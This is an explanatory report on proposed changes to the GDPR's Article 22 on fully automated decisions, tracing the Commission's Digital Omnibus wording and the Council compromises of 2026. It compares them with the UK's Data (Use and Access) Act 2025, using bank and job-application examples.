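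Suppose a French bank receives 500 mortgage applications a month and has enough staff to read them all. Today, having enough staff makes it very hard for the bank to argue that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's wording, staffing would no longer matter. The bank could also claim that every credit decision is necessary for the contract, because it must reach some decision before it can lend. If the courts agreed, the necessity requirement would exclude very few automated lending decisions. It would still exclude decisions unrelated to any contract, such as a benefits office's choice of whom to investigate.

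Article 47 of France's Data Protection Act incorporates the GDPR's contract exception, so a wider exception would apply to French companies without a vote in France.

The proposal also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It replaces the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a single paragraph 1, but the remaining paragraphs, which contain the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data, still refer to paragraph 2. Judges would presumably apply them to the new list, though the mistake is awkward in an amendment intended to make the law more certain.

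### What the member states changed

The Commission can only propose. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament must agree on the final text.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. Later that month Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a first compromise text that deleted the new version of Article 22 and its recital.

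France approved, and its written comments in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) support keeping the current wording and the principle of a prohibition. Poland opposed the deletion, although it also disliked the Commission's "regardless" clause. It wanted lawmakers to clarify what "necessary" means, interpret it restrictively and keep fully automated decisions exceptional. It argued that companies and individuals need that clarity more now that AI is more widely used.

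On 17 March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the proposal to weaken Article 22 was "no longer present" in the Council's draft. This was correct at the time but out of date a month later.

Cyprus put an amendment to Article 22 back into its second compromise. According to the explanatory note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), this version leaves the prohibition, the right not to be subject to such decisions and the three exceptions unchanged. The Commission's clarification that a company relying on the contract exception should not have to show that only software could have taken the decision remains only in recital 38.

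Cyprus took the joint opinion into account when preparing this text. In its note, it credits the data protection authorities with ideas on sensitive data and advertising cookies, but says the compromise on Article 22 came from requests by member states.

The April version is considerably weaker than the Commission's. The bank would not have to prove that a human decision is impossible, but neither the Working Party nor the CNIL requires that proof anyway. A regulator could therefore follow the April recital and still ask the bank why its staff can't read 500 files, a question the Commission's wording would make irrelevant.

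A recital also cannot create an exception by itself, although it can influence how judges read the article, as recital 71 did in SCHUFA. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticises the Council for moving the reform's substance from articles into recitals. He argues that this gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. His criticism is of the whole package, but it fits Article 22 well, because companies gain little certainty from a recital that a regulator can reconcile with its existing position.

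A third compromise followed in May. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, recital 38 now also stated that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions.

### Where the proposal stands

The governments failed to agree before the summer. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not* reports that Germany and Poland led a group large enough to block the text at the end of June. Poland had commented on Article 22, but it also objected to the rules on reporting data breaches and to several other changes, so Article 22 may not have been the reason for its opposition.

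Ireland took over the Council's chair in July, and the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can start once the Parliament has adopted its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin of 24 November from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. EU leaders had called in March for agreement on simplification measures by the end of the year, according to a Council of the EU note from June. That deadline now looks unrealistic for the GDPR changes. Article 22 therefore still applies unchanged in December 2026.

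The effect of the Council's October position on Article 22 is less certain. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), another law firm's summary, goes through the GDPR changes without mentioning automated decisions. The governments have probably kept the prohibition, since a return to the Commission's version would have been newsworthy. But a short summary could easily leave out one sentence in a recital.

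The spring drafts are also an unreliable guide to the outcome. In April, Cyprus dropped a separate provision that would have helped companies justify using personal data for AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the privacy organisation noyb, reports that the provision was back by October.

In the Parliament, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the joint draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, but members can still amend it. noyb expects most of the centre-right European People's Party to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left defends the current ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the package. Liberties, a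 civil liberties organisation, warned in June that the Parliament might be more willing than the Council to reduce protections. The Commission's wording could therefore return during the talks.

### What the United Kingdom did

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025. Its section on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

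For ordinary personal data, a company no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent before it lets software decide alone. It still needs a legal basis, as it does for any other use of the data. Often this will be its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the person's. It may not base the decision on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which organisations don't have to do this weighing.

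In return, the company must have safeguards for every fully automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. It must inform the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The UK kept tighter limits for sensitive data, close to those in the EU rule. If a decision rests even partly on information about health, religion or another special category, software may make it alone in only two situations. In the first, the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. In the second, the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and using the sensitive data serves a substantial public interest.

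The Act treats a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU law leaves that standard to guidelines and court rulings, so a British applicant has a stronger legal basis for challenging a decision that a clerk merely clicked to approve. But the Act does not define meaningful involvement. It only requires anyone assessing it to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A loan officer who confirms nearly every credit score would therefore struggle to show meaningful involvement.

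The government can fill the gap with regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement. It could require enough time for each file, as the CNIL does, or accept a fairly light check.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had already issued guidance on the old Article 22. The ICO expects human involvement to be active rather than a token gesture, so someone must review the decision before it takes effect and have the discretion to change it. In June 2025 the ICO announced plans to update this guidance for the new law.

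The Act also gives companies less reason to pretend that a human made an automated decision. In France, a company that no exception covers breaks the law if its software decides alone, so it has a strong reason to present a clerk's click as a human decision. A British company can usually admit that the decision was automated and offer the safeguards, though it still has some reason to claim that a human decided, since that would let it avoid providing them.

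### One rejected job application

Suppose an insurer receives 600 applications for five jobs handling claims, and its software rejects 480 of them the same evening. One of the rejected applicants has nine years of relevant experience, which the software did not count because she listed it under an unfamiliar heading. A recruiter would need about four minutes to read each rejected application, or 32 hours for all of them.

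Under the current EU rule, the insurer should not have sent the rejections. Losing the chance of a job can be a similarly significant effect, and only the contract exception could apply, because no law authorises the automation and applicants are in a poor position to consent freely. The Working Party accepted that exception for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but 32 hours of reading is manageable when filling five jobs, and the CNIL is stricter about recruitment. The insurer must therefore have a recruiter read the applications before rejecting anyone.

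Under the Commission's wording, those 32 hours would no longer count against the insurer. It could argue that it has to select among applicants before it can sign employment contracts. The woman could answer that rejecting her was not necessary to enter into a contract with her, because the rejection prevented one. Her reading is reasonable, but the Working Party already accepts that the exception can cover sifting applicants, so the insurer would probably win. She would then have to ask for a review.

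Under the Council's April text, the result would depend on the regulator. The insurer would not have to prove that reading the applications was impossible, but the CNIL could still ask whether reading them was reasonable, and the insurer would struggle to explain why it was not.

In the UK, the insurer may let its software reject her if it has a legal basis and the safeguards are in place. It does not need to show that doing so was necessary.

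| Rule | May the software reject her alone? | Who must act first to get a human to read her application? |
|---|---|---|
| Current Article 22 | Almost certainly not | The insurer, before it decides |
| Commission's wording | Probably | The applicant, after the rejection |
| Council's April text | Doubtful | The insurer, unless it can justify automation |
| UK Act, ordinary data | Yes, with safeguards | The applicant, after the rejection |
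| UK Act, sensitive data | Probably not | The insurer, before it decides |

The last row could apply more often than employers expect. If the woman's CV mentions a year of cancer treatment and the software marks her down for the gap, the decision may rest partly on health data. The insurer would then need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and filling five posts is unlikely to qualify as a substantial public interest. A British employer whose software processes whole CVs will struggle to be sure that the software never uses such data.

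The looser rules save the recruiter time. If 5% of the rejected applicants ask for a review, she reads 24 applications in about an hour and a half instead of all 480 in 32 hours. But suppose the software wrongly rejected 48 of the 480. If those 48 are no more likely than the others to ask for a review, she will find only two or three of the mistakes, even if she judges every application she reads correctly. If a quarter of them ask because they know they are well qualified, she will find 12, and the other 36 will stay rejected.

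### The arguments for and against a general ban

The Commission's main argument is legal certainty. A European Parliament summary lists it among the aims of the GDPR amendments, and AAVIT, a Czech industry association, makes the same case for the whole package. There is good evidence that the current law is uncertain, since the article does not explain what makes a decision necessary for a contract, and even the cautious Polish government wants this clarified. The Commission's wording may not settle the matter, because companies and regulators could still disagree about which automated tools are "equally effective" and which is less intrusive.

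The argument from cost and speed favours automating decisions on small purchases on credit, but not on mortgages. It therefore supports an exception for small transactions better than a looser rule for every contract.

Supporters of reform could make a stronger argument from the experiments on human reviewers. If people often fail to correct software, and sometimes make its results worse, requiring a person to review decisions in advance may improve accuracy little for the money it costs. Companies might do more good by spending that money on testing their software. But this evidence also weakens the reformers' position, because both the Commission and the UK rely on human review as a safeguard. A recruiter who misses errors when she reads every application won't necessarily find them after an applicant complains, although a complaint that points to nine missing years would help her considerably.

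The best-supported argument against loosening the ban is that doing so would put the burden on individuals. A ban requires the organisation to act first, whereas a right to review helps only those who know about it and use it. The Dutch survey and the long campaign by Uber's drivers both suggest that many people would not use that right.

Critics also expect people to lose protection. According to the Council's June note, the Commission has stated that it does not intend to weaken existing standards. That is hard to reconcile with the contract clause, which is meant to let companies automate decisions that a human could take. It is less clear how much protection people would lose. Poland calls Article 22 an important safeguard against discrimination and algorithmic bias, but the professionals in the JRC experiment passed on some of a biased tool's discrimination. The ban is more reliable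 as a protection against decisions that no human has looked at than against biased decisions.

Neither reform directly addresses another weakness of a general ban, which is that it covers favourable decisions as well as harmful ones. Lawmakers could instead require a human only before a refusal, although the insurer would still have its 32 hours of reading. A company could also get around this rule by setting a very low bar for approval and offering bad terms to people it should have refused.

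The UK could soon provide some of the missing evidence. If the ICO collected figures on how many people ask for a review and how often reviewers change the result, lawmakers could see how much the safeguards achieve. They would also need an independent check of some unchallenged refusals to learn how many mistakes the safeguards miss.
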